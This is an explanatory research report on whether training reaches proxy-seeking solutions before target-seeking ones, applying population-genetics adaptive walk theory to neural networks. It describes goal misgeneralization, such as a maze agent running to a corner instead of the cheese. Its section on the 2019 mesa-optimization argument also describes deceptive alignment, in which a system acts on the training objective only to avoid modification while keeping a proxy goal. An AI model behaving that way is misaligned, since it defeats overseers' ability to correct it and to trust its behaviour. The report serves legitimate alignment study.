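# Which solutions a learning process reaches first: adaptive walk theory, proxies and neural networks

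## What is the question about proxies, targets and learning order?

Learning order is the sequence in which a machine learning system acquires abilities and habits during training. It matters for AI safety because a training signal usually rewards both what its designers intended (the target) and other things that correlate with it (proxies), and a system can end up pursuing either. In population genetics, which studies how gene variants spread, the theory of adaptive walks describes mathematically the steps by which a population adapts. If training works enough like evolution, this theory might predict whether a system will learn to pursue a proxy before it learns to pursue the target.

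In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to steer a mouse through video-game mazes. The network earned a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. A program generated the mazes, so the network could not rely on memorising one route and had to learn to find its way. When the researchers then put the cheese in random places, the mouse went to the upper right corner instead of the cheese.

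The reward had been correct throughout. In the training mazes, though, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner came to the same thing, so no reward the network ever received favoured one over the other. Langosco and colleagues also loosened the link, letting the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and the network went on using location as its guide until the region was quite large. (CoinRun, a game with a coin in place of the cheese, gave them a similar result.)

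### Seeking as a matter of behaviour

This report defines target-seeking and proxy-seeking by behaviour, so classifying a network does not require knowing whether it "really wanted" the cheese or the corner. A target-seeking solution is a trained system whose behaviour tracks what its designers meant the training signal to reward (the target), even where proxies diverge from it. A proxy-seeking solution is a trained system whose behaviour tracks something that only correlated with the target during training. A target-seeking network would have gone to the cheese wherever it was in the maze. The network that Langosco and colleagues trained went to the corner instead, so it was proxy-seeking.

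*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the coin game, states the same idea compactly and formally. The agent behaves as if maximising some other reward both during and after training, but this coincides with maximising the true reward only during training. This matters because systems that act alike in training can act very differently in use, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out about AI motivations in general.

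*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) sorts mazes by whether they can be used to tell the two solutions apart. A maze is non-distinguishing when every best policy (rule for choosing actions) for the proxy is also a best policy for the true goal. It is distinguishing when some best policy for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set margin. Training only on non-distinguishing mazes never penalizes an agent for running to the corner.

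Behavioural definitions can confuse pursuing the wrong goal with simply failing. A mouse that gets stuck against a wall also misses the cheese, but we wouldn't call that corner-seeking. Langosco and colleagues separated such cases in a simple grid world with a fixed start and a fixed goal. A policy that succeeds there might later head for the goal's old square, find the goal wherever it is, or follow one memorised route and move at random once off it. They compared how well each path fitted the hypothesis that the policy was heading for some square and the hypothesis that it was following an arbitrary rule without a goal. Theestimated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for the policy that headed for the old square and 0.07 for the one that had memorised a route.

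That deals with incompetence, but two problems remain. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition Langosco and colleagues use requires low reward in the new situation without fixing how low. And a generous enough observer can attribute an objective to anything. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bottle cap, which can be described as pursuing the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. So the claim that a system seeks a proxy has content only if one names the proxy beforehand and uses it to predict behaviour in new situations.

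### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as a picture of a maze, into an output, such as a move. The output depends on many adjustable numbers in the calculation, called parameters. The designers choose a training loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples, and a procedure that automatically adjusts the parameters to lower it. When training uses rewards, the procedure adjusts them to increase the reward instead.

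The usual procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all parameters a small way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size, each update is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where the gradient ∇L lists, parameter by parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Take a network with just two parameters, slopes of 4 and 1, and a step size of 0.01. One parameter falls by 0.04 and the other by 0.01, both in the same update. The calculation then starts again from the new position.

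Each step of gradient descent depends only on the slope at the current parameter values, so gradient descent will not normally find a far better solution elsewhere unless a path of more or less steady improvement leads there. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "reachability" for whether a solution can be reached in this way.

### Evolution as an uphill walk

Evolution also proceeds by local improvement, but by a different mechanism. A mutation is a change in an organism's genetic sequence. Fitness is the ability to survive and reproduce. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* describes several ways modellers quantify it, but the expected number of surviving offspring is close enough for an introduction. Selection is the process by which fitter types become more common because they leave more offspring. The selection coefficient, s, is a mutant's relative fitness advantage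 over the current type, so a mutant with s = 0.01 leaves on average one percent more offspring.

A mutation reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. Most beneficial mutations never do, because each begins as a single copy and can be lost by chance. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* calculates that a mutation with a small advantage has about a 37 percent chance of disappearing in its first generation. *Adaptive walks and distribution of beneficial fitness effects* (2013) gives the overall chance of fixation for a mutation with advantage s as roughly 1 − e^(−2s), which is 2 percent for s = 0.01 and 18 percent for s = 0.1.

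The constant depends on the model. In the Moran process, where one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, the formula in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* gives a fixation probability of about 1 percent for the same one-percent advantage. In both models, the great majority of small improvements are lost by chance, while harmful mutations almost never fix in a large population.

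In the fitness landscape, which Sewall Wright introduced in 1932, every possible genetic sequence is a location, its fitness is the height, and its neighbours are the sequences one mutation away. An adaptive walk is a series of single mutations, each increasing fitness, by which a population climbs to a local optimum. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two simple versions. A greedy walk always moves to the fittest neighbour, while a random walk is equally likely to move to any fitter neighbour.

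Several mutations may be spreading at once in a real population, so treating it as a single walker needs justification. The standard justification is to assume a regime called strong selection, weak mutation, which *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) describes. Mutation is weak when beneficial mutations arise so rarely that each one fixes or dies out before the next appears. Selection is strong when the population size multiplied by the typical fitness difference is much greater than one, so that only beneficial mutations have a real chance of fixing. *Length of adaptive walk on uncorrelated and correlated fitness landscapes* (2014) explains that one point on the landscape can then represent the entire population. The point moves uphill until it reaches a local peak, where no single mutation helps, although some pair of mutations might.

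### First, best and last

We can ask which solution training reaches first, which scores best on the training data, and which remains when training ends. These questions can have different answers, but arguments about proxies often fail to distinguish them.

In the original maze, the cheese is in the corner, so corner-seeking and cheese-seeking earn the same reward. Suppose that a small share α of the training mazes have the cheese somewhere else, and that the total reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most α on average compared with a perfect one. Real training stops a little short of the best possible score. If it can settle on any policy within ε of that score, corner-seeking remains a possible result whenever α is no larger than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. They make clear that it shows only that this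 result is possible, since it does not model which of the acceptable policies training tends to find.

In their version of the maze, standard training on a fixed mixture of mazes kept producing proxy-seeking networks until about 10 percent of the mazes distinguished the proxy from the target. In a variant where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 percent was enough to prevent this.

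These figures describe networks at the end of training, so they don't show which behavior came first. A network might have run to the corner from early on, or it might have followed the cheese for a while before it began running to the corner. Finding out requires testing the network repeatedly during training.

Much of the discussion of AI motives has been about which motives score well in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a summary of how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, and examines which motivations would lead to behaviour that training reinforces. The post does not assume that training finds the optimum, and it acknowledges that the model will help little if each change depends heavily on the system's existing habits. Training may also favour a motivation because it improves its reward faster than the alternatives,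 an idea that *Physics of RL: toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward-seeking* introduced to this discussion.

Which solution is reached first affects the finished system only if training stops early or early solutions persist. Fitness landscapes illustrate how much persistence can matter. If every mutation has the same effect whatever other mutations are present, the landscape has a single peak. Five beneficial mutations can then arrive in any of 120 orders, and every order raises fitness at each step and ends at the same peak. On a rugged landscape, which has several peaks, the first step can determine which one the population reaches. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a population with two fitter neighbours. A greedy walk takes the better one and ends on one peak, while a random walk may take the other and end on a different peak.

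Something similar can happen in training, where researchers call it path dependence. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution depends on the strategies a system tries early. But if training runs long enough and later solutions displace earlier ones, a system could go through a proxy-seeking phase that doesn't affect how it behaves after training.

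### Proxy alignment and the 2019 argument

The idea that proxies come first appears in the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which has the narrower subject of mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that itself searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. It is robustly aligned if its internal objective agrees with the training objective across situations, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but not reliably beyond it. Proxy alignment is a form of pseudo-alignment in which the system has learned to optimise a proxy of the training objective instead of the objective itself.

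One of their examples is a cleaning robot that maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot maximises the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It also cleans well, until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

Their argument about order starts from the fact that training is local: gradient descent adjusts each parameter given the current state of all the others. It therefore does little to develop a component that is useful only in combination with others until those others exist, so components with few dependencies should develop earlier. A system that pursues a proxy needs a model of how its actions affect the proxy. A system that pursues the target through that proxy also needs a model of how the proxy affects the target, and this second model is useless without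 the first. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that such systems might first become competent at optimising proxies and then "possibly" become more robustly aligned.

They call the argument informal, and it depends on the computation dividing up in this way. That division is plausible for the sweeping robot but not for the mouse, because finding cheese does not require any model of corners. If the network did learn the corner first, it must have been for another reason. The word "possibly" also leaves open whether the proxy persists. A capable enough system might come to understand the training objective and act on it merely to avoid modification, while keeping the proxy as its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and it would let an early proxy survive even though the system behaves well.

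Behavioural proxy-seeking is a broader notion than proxy alignment, since a network can qualify without any internal search. That makes it easier to test, but it also means we can't rely on the assumptions about internal structure that supported the 2019 argument. Hubinger and colleagues compared training with evolution, which left humans caring more about food and company than about spreading their genes, but only as an analogy. Adaptive walk theory is more exact because it assigns probabilities to individual steps.

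Applying that theory to trained systems depends on three conditions. In the biological models, early steps of adaptation must differ from later ones in some regular way. Gradient descent must resemble an adaptive walk in the respects that matter for those results, even though it moves every parameter at once and involves no population. Proxies must also be the kind of solution that early steps favour. If all three conditions hold, training should reach a proxy-seeking solution before a target-seeking one. Experiments that track networks through training can test this prediction directly. They can less easily confirm the biological explanation, because networks might learn proxies first for reasons unrelated to adaptive walks.

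## How large are the early steps of adaptation, and how does pleiotropy limit them?

In the standard model of adaptation, the first mutations to fix have larger effects, on average, than later ones. "Effect size" here means how far a mutation moves an organism's traits, unless the text mentions fitness, in which case it means how much the mutation changes fitness.

### Fisher's geometric model

Ronald Fisher introduced the model in 1930 to represent how an organism must suit its environment in many respects at once. The model treats the organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each independent trait. One point in this space, the optimum, is the best combination of traits for the current environment, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves an organism at distance z from the optimum by a step of length r in a random direction. The mutation helps if it brings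 the organism closer to the optimum.

Let θ be the angle between the step and the straight line to the optimum. By the law of cosines,

(new distance)² = z² − 2zr cos θ + r²,

which is smaller than z² exactly when cos θ > r/2z. So longer steps need better aim. In three dimensions every value of cos θ between −1 and 1 is equally likely, which makes the chance of improvement ½(1 − r/2z). This is the formula Fisher gave. A tiny step has almost an even chance of helping. A step of length 2z or more has none, because it overshoots whatever its direction.

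Aim gets worse as the number of traits grows. A random step spreads its length over all n dimensions, so usually only a small part of it points towards or away from the optimum. For large n, cos θ roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that a mutation helps is then about

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Simulations in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) show that the approximation is very good from about ten dimensions up.

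For an organism at distance z = 1 from the optimum, a step of 0.1 helps with probability 0.44 if the organism has ten traits and 0.31 if it has 100. For a step of 0.5, the same increase in traits lowers the probability from 0.21 to 0.006, or from about one in five to about one in 160.

Fisher concluded that adaptation consists of very small changes, and many biologists agreed. Later genetic evidence suggested that some of these changes are large. In *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, Orr (1999) pointed out that as few as five regions of the genome account for the differences between maize and its wild ancestor, and that the same single change in a protein makes insects from at least three orders resistant to one class of insecticide.

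### Why medium-sized mutations fix most often

Fisher's argument covers whether a mutation is beneficial but not whether it survives. In 1983 the population geneticist Motoo Kimura added the chance of fixation, which is about twice the selection coefficient s when s is small, so larger improvements are more likely to fix. If fitness is proportional to exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the optimum, s is roughly z times the reduction in that distance. The table applies this to an organism with 100 traits at z = 1.

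| Step length r | Chance that the mutation helps | Average chance that a helpful one fixes | Fixations per 100,000 new mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.0016 | about 75 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.013 | about 400 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.021 | about 330 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.032 | about 20 |

The shortest steps help almost half the time, but even those that help nearly always die out. The longest steps are the most likely to fix if they help, but they hardly ever do. If all step lengths arise equally often, as Kimura assumed, most mutations that fix are therefore of intermediate length. The chance of fixing peaks near r = 0.12 in this example and near r = 0.39 with ten traits, so the length most likely to fix depends heavily on how many traits a mutation affects.

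### Whole walks and the first step

Kimura's calculation describes one step from a given distance. Each fixed mutation brings the population closer to the optimum, though, and so changes the odds for the next. In 1998 Orr worked out what happens over an entire walk. The sizes of the mutations that fix along the way follow an approximately exponential distribution, with many small effects and a few large ones. (In an exponential distribution about 63 percent of values are below the average, and about 5 percent are more than three times the average.)

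Orr's first derivation assumed that mutations shrink in proportion as the population nears the optimum, an assumption that may be unrealistic for many traits. He therefore ran simulations with 25 traits in which mutation sizes came from the same distribution throughout, with an average of a tenth of the starting distance to the optimum. He stopped the walks after 75, 90 or 95 percent of that distance and collected more than 12,000 fixed mutations in each case. Their sizes were nearly exponentially distributed every time, and remained so when he skewed new mutations further towards small sizes.

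The result held as long as small mutations were more common than large ones and the average mutation was short compared with the starting distance. Geneticists can rarely measure a mutation's total effect on an organism, so Orr also tracked effects on single traits. These effects followed the exponential pattern only roughly.

The exponential distribution pools all the steps of a walk, so it contains no information about their order. *The Population Genetics of Adaptation* (Orr 2002) describes the average effects of successive mutations to fix as an approximately geometric sequence, in which each average is nearly the same fraction of the one before. This is because each step repeats the previous problem on a smaller scale. A population at distance 0.5 facing steps of 0.05 has the same odds of improvement as one at distance 1 facing steps of 0.1, because Fisher's formula depends on step size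 and distance only through their ratio, r/z.

Step length can decline very gradually. If all step lengths arise equally often, the same approximations imply that each mutation that fixes removes, on average, a fraction 1.6/n of the remaining distance to the optimum. For an organism with 100 traits at z = 1, the first mutation to fix has an average length of about 0.19 but brings the population about 0.016 closer to the optimum. The second is on average 1.6 percent shorter than the first, and the tenth is about 86 percent as long as the first. With 25 traits, the tenth is about 55 percent as long as the first.

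The claim is that the first step has the largest expected effect on traits. It need not be the largest step in any particular walk, because the sizes possible at each step vary much more than the average size changes from one step to the next. It also need not cover much of the distance to the optimum. Orr notes that the largest mutation fixed in a walk is bigger on average than Fisher's or Kimura's analysis suggested, but that individual mutations typically make little progress towards the optimum, especially in organisms with many traits.

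The result also concerns only the length of the steps. Which traits the first step changes depends on where the optimum lies and which mutations happen to arise. So for trained systems, the claim that early steps are large does not by itself favour a proxy over a target. Someone would have to show that moving to the proxy is the larger available step. The mutational landscape model of DNA sequences addresses more directly how much fitness the first step gains.

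Orr's results assume that the environment changes once and the optimum then stays put. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, let the optimum move gradually. In their model, the sizes of the mutations that fix depend largely on how fast the environment changes compared with the population's capacity to adapt. A population that keeps pace with a slowly moving optimum never has the large initial distance from the optimum that makes early steps large.

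Bacterial experiments support one premise of the theory, that organisms further from the optimum have more improvements available. The experiments in *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* started from six strains whose protein-making machinery was damaged to different degrees. Populations descended from three of the strains gained an average of 0.8, 1.7 and 2.0 mutations in that machinery. Populations from the other three, which were fitter to begin with, gained none. The correlation between a strain's initial fitness and the number of these mutations was −0.993. These are counts of improvements in the damaged machinery, so they don't test whether the sizes of the improvements declined geometrically.

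Adaptive walks can also end in different places even when trait space has a single optimum. For example, an organism might be 1 unit short in some trait, with two different mutations available that would each add 0.8. Either one alone leaves it 0.2 from the optimum, but both together overshoot by 0.6, so whichever mutation fixes first makes the other harmful. This is epistasis, the dependence of a mutation's effect on which other mutations are present. Park, Hwang and Krug (2020), in *Distribution of the number of fitness maxima in Fisher's Geometric Model*, analyse a version of the model with a finite set of possible mutations and find that the number of local peaks can grow exponentially with the size of that set. The effects of mutations nearly add up far from the optimum, but closer to it, the mutations already fixed increasingly determine which others still help.

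### Pleiotropy as the reason large steps fail

Pleiotropy occurs when one gene or mutation affects several traits. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, gives the example of mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, which is mainly a lung disease, and also make men infertile. In vertical pleiotropy, one effect leads to another, as when the sickle-cell mutation deforms red blood cells, which then block small vessels and starve organs of blood. In horizontal pleiotropy, the effects arise separately. For example, some mutations in a gene active in both the eye and the heart are associated with cataracts and with heart disease. Pleiotropy is antagonistic when a mutation improves one trait and worsens another.

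Fisher's model assumes universal pleiotropy, because a step in a random direction changes every trait at least slightly. If an organism has 100 traits, 99 of them perfect and one short by 1 unit, a mutation of length 0.5 that acted only on the faulty trait, and in the right direction, would halve the organism's distance from the optimum. But a random mutation of that length typically changes each trait by about 0.05. Even if it improves the faulty trait by 0.1, twice the typical amount, the organism ends up worse off. The fault shrinks to 0.9, but the small changes to the other 99 traits bring the total distance from the optimum to about 1.02.

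If the whole mutation were a fifth as long, in the same direction, the faulty trait would improve by only 0.02, but the total distance would fall to about 0.985. The benefit of a step grows in proportion to its length, while the harm from its side effects grows with the square of its length. A long step can therefore fail even when a shorter step in the same direction succeeds. Large steps can succeed often only if something keeps their side effects small.

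### The cost of complexity

Pleiotropy also slows adaptation as a whole. In *Adaptation and the cost of complexity* (2000), Orr combined Fisher's geometry with the probability of fixation to calculate how fast a population approaches its optimum. Following the derivation in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity*, with time counted in mutations, the rate is

dz/dt ≈ −(2r²/n) M(x) z, where x = r√n / 2z

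and M is a function that decreases as x grows. The factor 1/n comes from two factors of 1/√n. The progress made by a typical helpful mutation is proportional to r/√n. Progress counts once as distance gained and again in the probability of fixation, since a mutation that gains less also has a smaller s. M(x) then adds a further penalty, because fewer mutations of a given length help when there are more traits.

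The rate of adaptation therefore falls at least as fast as 1/n. For very short mutations, going from ten traits to 100 makes adaptation about ten times slower. The same change makes it about 18 times slower at r = 0.1 and z = 1, and nearly a thousand times slower at r = 0.5. A complex organism can avoid some of this slowdown if its mutations are shorter. Adaptation is fastest when x is a little above 0.9, whatever the number of traits, so the best step length shrinks as 1/√n. But even if every organism's mutations were the best length for it, the rate would fall as 1/n².

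Orr's calculation assumes that every mutation affects every trait and that a mutation's total length does not depend on how many traits it affects. Critics have questioned both assumptions.

*Modularity and the Cost of Complexity* (Welch and Waxman, 2003) describes the predicted cost as surprising and examines changes to the model that might reduce it. One is modular pleiotropy, in which a mutation affects only a subset of the traits. Suppose 100 traits are divided into ten modules of ten, and each mutation affects one module. If the organism is equally far from the optimum in every trait, a step of a given length has about the same chance of helping as it would without modules, according to Fisher's formula. The mutation disturbs fewer traits, but there is also less to gain within any one module, and these two effects cancel.

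Modularity matters more when the organism's problem lies in a single module. It then makes large steps more likely to help and small steps less likely to help. A step of 0.5 within that module helps with probability 0.21, as it would in an organism with only ten traits. Nine in ten mutations hit other modules and do only harm, so the overall probability is 0.021, still more than three times the 0.006 without modules. For steps of 0.1, modularity lowers the overall probability from 0.31 to 0.044.

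Newer models apply Fisher's geometry separately to each part of the organism. In one model in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, each of two functions has its own underlying traits and its own optimum, and every mutation affects only one function. Whether real organisms resemble this kind of model more than Fisher's depends on how many traits a typical mutation affects.

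### How many traits does a mutation affect?

Wagner and co-authors (2008) studied the question in mice from crosses between two inbred lines, one selected for large bodies and the other for small. Zhang reports that the study genotyped 1,040 mice at 471 genetic markers and found 120 regions of the genome associated with differences in one or more of 70 skeletal traits. Half of these regions affected six traits or fewer.

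Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010) started from known genetic changes instead. They analysed data on yeast with single genes deleted, mice with single genes disabled, and nematode worms with single genes suppressed. The table shows Zhang's summary of the results.

| Data | Traits examined | Median number affected |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse genome regions, skeleton | 70 | 6 (8.6%) |
| Yeast genes, cell shape and structure | 279 | 7 (2%) |
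| Yeast genes, growth in different environments | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Yeast genes, physiological functions | 120 | 1 (1%) |
| Nematode genes, early embryo | 44 | 4 (9%) |
| Mouse genes, form and physiology | 308 | 6 (2%) |

In every dataset, most genes or regions affected few traits, and a small number affected many. The links between genes and traits also clustered into modules far more strongly than in random networks with the same number of links per gene and per trait.

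These counts are probably too low. A study can detect only effects larger than its measurement error, and Zhang acknowledges that limited statistical power may have caused underestimates. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* raises the same objection to the yeast and mouse data, where strict thresholds to avoid false positives make it likely that real effects were missed. It contrasts these data with fruit fly experiments in which 41 percent of inserted mutations affected starvation resistance, 37 percent affected the startle response and 35 percent affected aggression. With percentages that high for such different traits, many mutations must affect more than one.

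Biologists have no agreed way to count traits. The lengths of a person's left and right arms might be two traits or one. Zhang regards universal pleiotropy, the idea that every mutation affects every trait, as unfalsifiable because its defenders can always reply that the missing effects were too small to detect. The size of adaptive steps depends less on the number of traits affected than on the combined harm from the side effects, and many tiny side effects may do less harm than one large one.

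A gene's pleiotropic effects can also vary between strains. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* measured how disabling the same 100 regulatory genes in two strains of yeast changed the activity of other genes. About 85 percent of the side effects differed between the strains. The shared effects tended to relate to the disabled gene's own function.

The mouse data also contradict Orr's assumption about total length. *Scaling pleiotropic effects with organismal complexity*, a conference abstract on 102 regions affecting the mouse skeleton, reports that a region's total effect increases strongly with the number of traits it affects. The increase remained after correcting for correlated traits and detection limits.

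The total length of a mutation can be written as r = a·nᵇ, where n is now the number of traits it affects. Orr assumes b = 0. If each trait changes by the same amount however many traits the mutation affects, b = 0.5. Zhang reports estimates of about 0.60 for yeast cell traits and 0.72 for a set of traits in the plant *Arabidopsis*. Substituting nᵇ for r turns the factor r²/n in the rate of adaptation into n²ᵇ⁻¹, which falls with n when b = 0 but rises with n when b is above 0.5. The other factor, M(x), still falls with n, so with the measured values of b the rate is highest at an intermediate degree of pleiotropy. In the *Arabidopsis* study, the genetic variants with the strongest signs of positive selection were moderately pleiotropic.

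This seriously weakens Orr's conclusion that complexity must slow adaptation, but not his explanation of why large steps fail. When b is positive, x grows even faster with n, so a highly pleiotropic mutation is even less likely to be beneficial. Adaptation can still go faster because the few that are beneficial increase fitness more and are more likely to fix.

### Why established mutations show fewer trade-offs

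A mutation can also involve a trade-off, meaning that it is beneficial in one context and harmful in another. It can still spread if its net effect is positive. *Predicting the prevalence of genetic trade-offs among adaptive substitutions* (Connallon, Czuppon and colleagues, 2025) extended Fisher's model to populations that face selection in two contexts with different optima. The contexts might be two habitats, the two sexes, two components of fitness such as survival and fertility, or environments that alternate between generations.

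In all four scenarios, trade-offs were less common among mutations that became established than among new beneficial ones. A mutation is established if it escapes chance loss and spreads as far as selection will carry it. Mutations with trade-offs tend to have small net benefits, because a cost in one context offsets some of the gain, and mutations with small net benefits are the most likely to be lost by chance.

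For two habitats with equally distant optima, the probability that a mutation with net benefit s involves a trade-off is

1 − erf( s / (mz√(1 − cos θ)) ),

where m is the typical size of a mutation's effect on one trait, z is the distance to each optimum and θ is now the angle between the directions to the two optima. The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. Take m = 0.05, z = 1 and an angle of 60 degrees. A mutation with a net benefit of 1 percent then has about a 69 percent chance of involving a trade-off. With a net benefit of 5 percent the chance is about 5 percent.

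Changes in population size affect how often chance eliminates weakly beneficial mutations. Connallon and colleagues approximate the probability that a beneficial mutation becomes established as 2((1 + s)R − 1), where s is the mutation's fitness advantage and R is the factor by which the population grows each generation. In a stable population (R = 1), the probability is 2 percent for s = 0.01 and 10 percent for s = 0.05. If the population grows by 2 percent per generation, the probabilities rise to about 6 and 14 percent. The weaker mutation's probability roughly triples, while the stronger one's increases by less than half, so growing populations accumulate more trade-offs.

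In a population that shrinks by 2 percent per generation, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has essentially no chance of becoming established, because its advantage is smaller than the rate of decline. A mutation with a 5 percent advantage has a chance of about 6 percent. Declining populations therefore adapt mainly through mutations that are beneficial in both contexts. These predictions come from equations and simulations of haploid populations, whose members carry one copy of each gene, with new mutations supplying the variation. Connallon and colleagues expect more trade-offs where adaptation draws on existing variation, since small-effect mutations are more common there.

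Connallon and colleagues expect trade-offs to become more common later in an adaptive walk, both among new mutations and among established ones. When a population is far from both optima, they may lie in much the same direction, so one mutation can bring it closer to both. As the population moves into the region between them, the directions diverge, and moving towards one increasingly means moving away from the other. Early steps should therefore be more broadly useful, as well as larger on average.

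That breadth extends only to contexts in which the population experiences selection. If a mutation is harmful only in an environment the population has never encountered, the harm does not reduce its net benefit, so the mutation is as likely to fix as an otherwise identical one without that harm.

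## Which of several available improvements does selection take first?

When several improvements are available, selection favours the larger ones but often takes a smaller one first. The mutational landscape model, which the population geneticist John Gillespie developed in the 1980s, gives the probability that each improvement is taken first. Unlike Fisher's model, it deals only with DNA sequences and their fitness, not with traits, so "effect size" in this section means effect on fitness. *The distribution of fitness effects during adaptive walks* describes this model and Orr's later work on it as the leading theory of adaptive walks.

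### The mutational landscape model

The model starts with a population in which every individual carries the same sequence. A gene of 1,000 bases has 3,000 neighbours, because each base can change into any of three others. The shared sequence was fitter than all its neighbours until a recent change in the environment, which dropped it to rank i, where rank 1 is the fittest among the sequence and its neighbours. This means i − 1 neighbours are now fitter. If i = 10, nine of the 3,000 possible mutations are improvements.

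Orr assumes that i is fairly small, for two reasons. Environments tend to resemble their recent past, so the sequence that was fittest before a change will rarely be among the least fit after it. A large share of mutations are also harmful or lethal in any environment, so the current type is unlikely to rank below them.

The model also assumes strong selection and weak mutation, though even an advantage of 0.1 percent counts as strong in a population of a million.

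Eventually one of the fitter neighbours spreads through the whole population. The population then has a new set of neighbours, almost all of which were two mutations away from the old sequence. In Gillespie's 1984 version, the fitness of each new neighbour is a random draw from the same distribution as before. Srivastava and colleagues list this assumption as House-of-Cards. As the population gets fitter, fewer of its neighbours are fitter still, and the walk ends when none are.

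### Why improvements two mutations away are out of reach

The model leaves out sequences two mutations away, even if one of them is far better than anything nearby. Suppose each of the two mutations is harmful without the other. Selection keeps removing carriers of just one, so they make up only about μ/d of the population, where μ is the chance per generation that a given mutation occurs and d is the carriers' fitness disadvantage. One of these carriers must then undergo the second mutation, which also has probability μ. Double mutants therefore arise at a rate proportional to μ², and the wait until one fixes is of order 1/μ² generations.

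Orr puts the mutation rate, μ, at about 10⁻⁹ per base. In a population of a million, if the intermediate single mutant has a 10 percent disadvantage (d = 0.1) and the double mutant has a 5 percent advantage, the wait for the double mutant is about a trillion generations. A single mutation with the same 5 percent advantage would take about 10,000. A larger population shortens both waits by the same factor, so the double mutant still takes 100 million times as long.

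The barrier weakens in organisms with very large populations or very high mutation rates, which is why Orr leaves RNA viruses out of his comparison with data. The barrier also depends on the first mutation being harmful. If the first mutation is itself an improvement, it can fix, and the second is then only one step away.

### The odds for each improvement

In a population of size N, neighbour j arises about Nμ times per generation, and each copy fixes with probability about 2sⱼ, where sⱼ is its selection coefficient. Copies of j that will fix therefore appear at a rate of about 2Nμsⱼ per generation.

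The first such copy to appear, of any type, determines the next step. When several independent events each have a constant rate, the chance that a particular one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The factors 2, N and μ are the same for every neighbour, so they cancel:

P(j fixes next) = sⱼ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sᵢ₋₁).

If two improvements have advantages of 3 percent and 1 percent, the larger one fixes first three times in four. Population size and the overall mutation rate affect how long the step takes but not which improvement fixes first.

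Biologists rarely know the selection coefficients of all the available mutations. Gillespie addressed this problem with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. If the fitnesses of the sequences are random draws from a distribution, the gaps between the few highest follow nearly the same pattern for many common distributions, including the normal and the exponential. If the gap between the best and the second best averages C, the next gap averages C/2, the one after that C/3, and so on. The best mutant therefore tends to be well ahead of the others, which are closer together in fitness.

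### The average rank of the next type

Orr used these gaps to calculate which rank the population moves to on average. If Δₖ is the gap between ranks k and k + 1, mutant j's advantage over the current type is Δⱼ + … + Δᵢ₋₁. The sum of all the mutants' advantages includes Δ₁ once, Δ₂ twice and Δₖ k times. Since Δₖ averages C/k, every gap contributes C on average. Each of the i − 1 gaps therefore accounts, on average, for 1/(i − 1) of the probability.

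The k mutants that lie above gap k divide its share equally among themselves. The average chance that mutant j fixes next is therefore

(1/(i − 1)) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/(i − 1)).

The mutants that divide the share of gap k have ranks 1 to k, which average (k + 1)/2. Averaging (k + 1)/2 over all the gaps, from k = 1 to k = i − 1, gives the mean rank of the next type:

(i + 2)/4.

The table works this out for a current type of rank 10 and compares natural selection with a random walk.

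| Rank of mutant | Average advantage | Chance under natural selection | Chance in a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83C | 31% | 11% |
| 2 | 1.83C | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 1.33C | 15% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.00C | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.75C | 8% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.55C | 6% | 11% |
| 7 | 0.38C | 4% | 11% |
| 8 | 0.24C | 3% | 11% |
| 9 | 0.11C | 1% | 11% |

When the current genotype ranks tenth in fitness, the best mutant is the most likely to fix first, but another one does so more than two-thirds of the time. A greedy walk would always move to rank 1, a random walk would move to rank 5 on average, and natural selection moves to rank 3 on average. For any starting rank i, natural selection's average is (i + 2)/4, which is the midpoint between 1 for a greedy walk and i/2 for a random walk.

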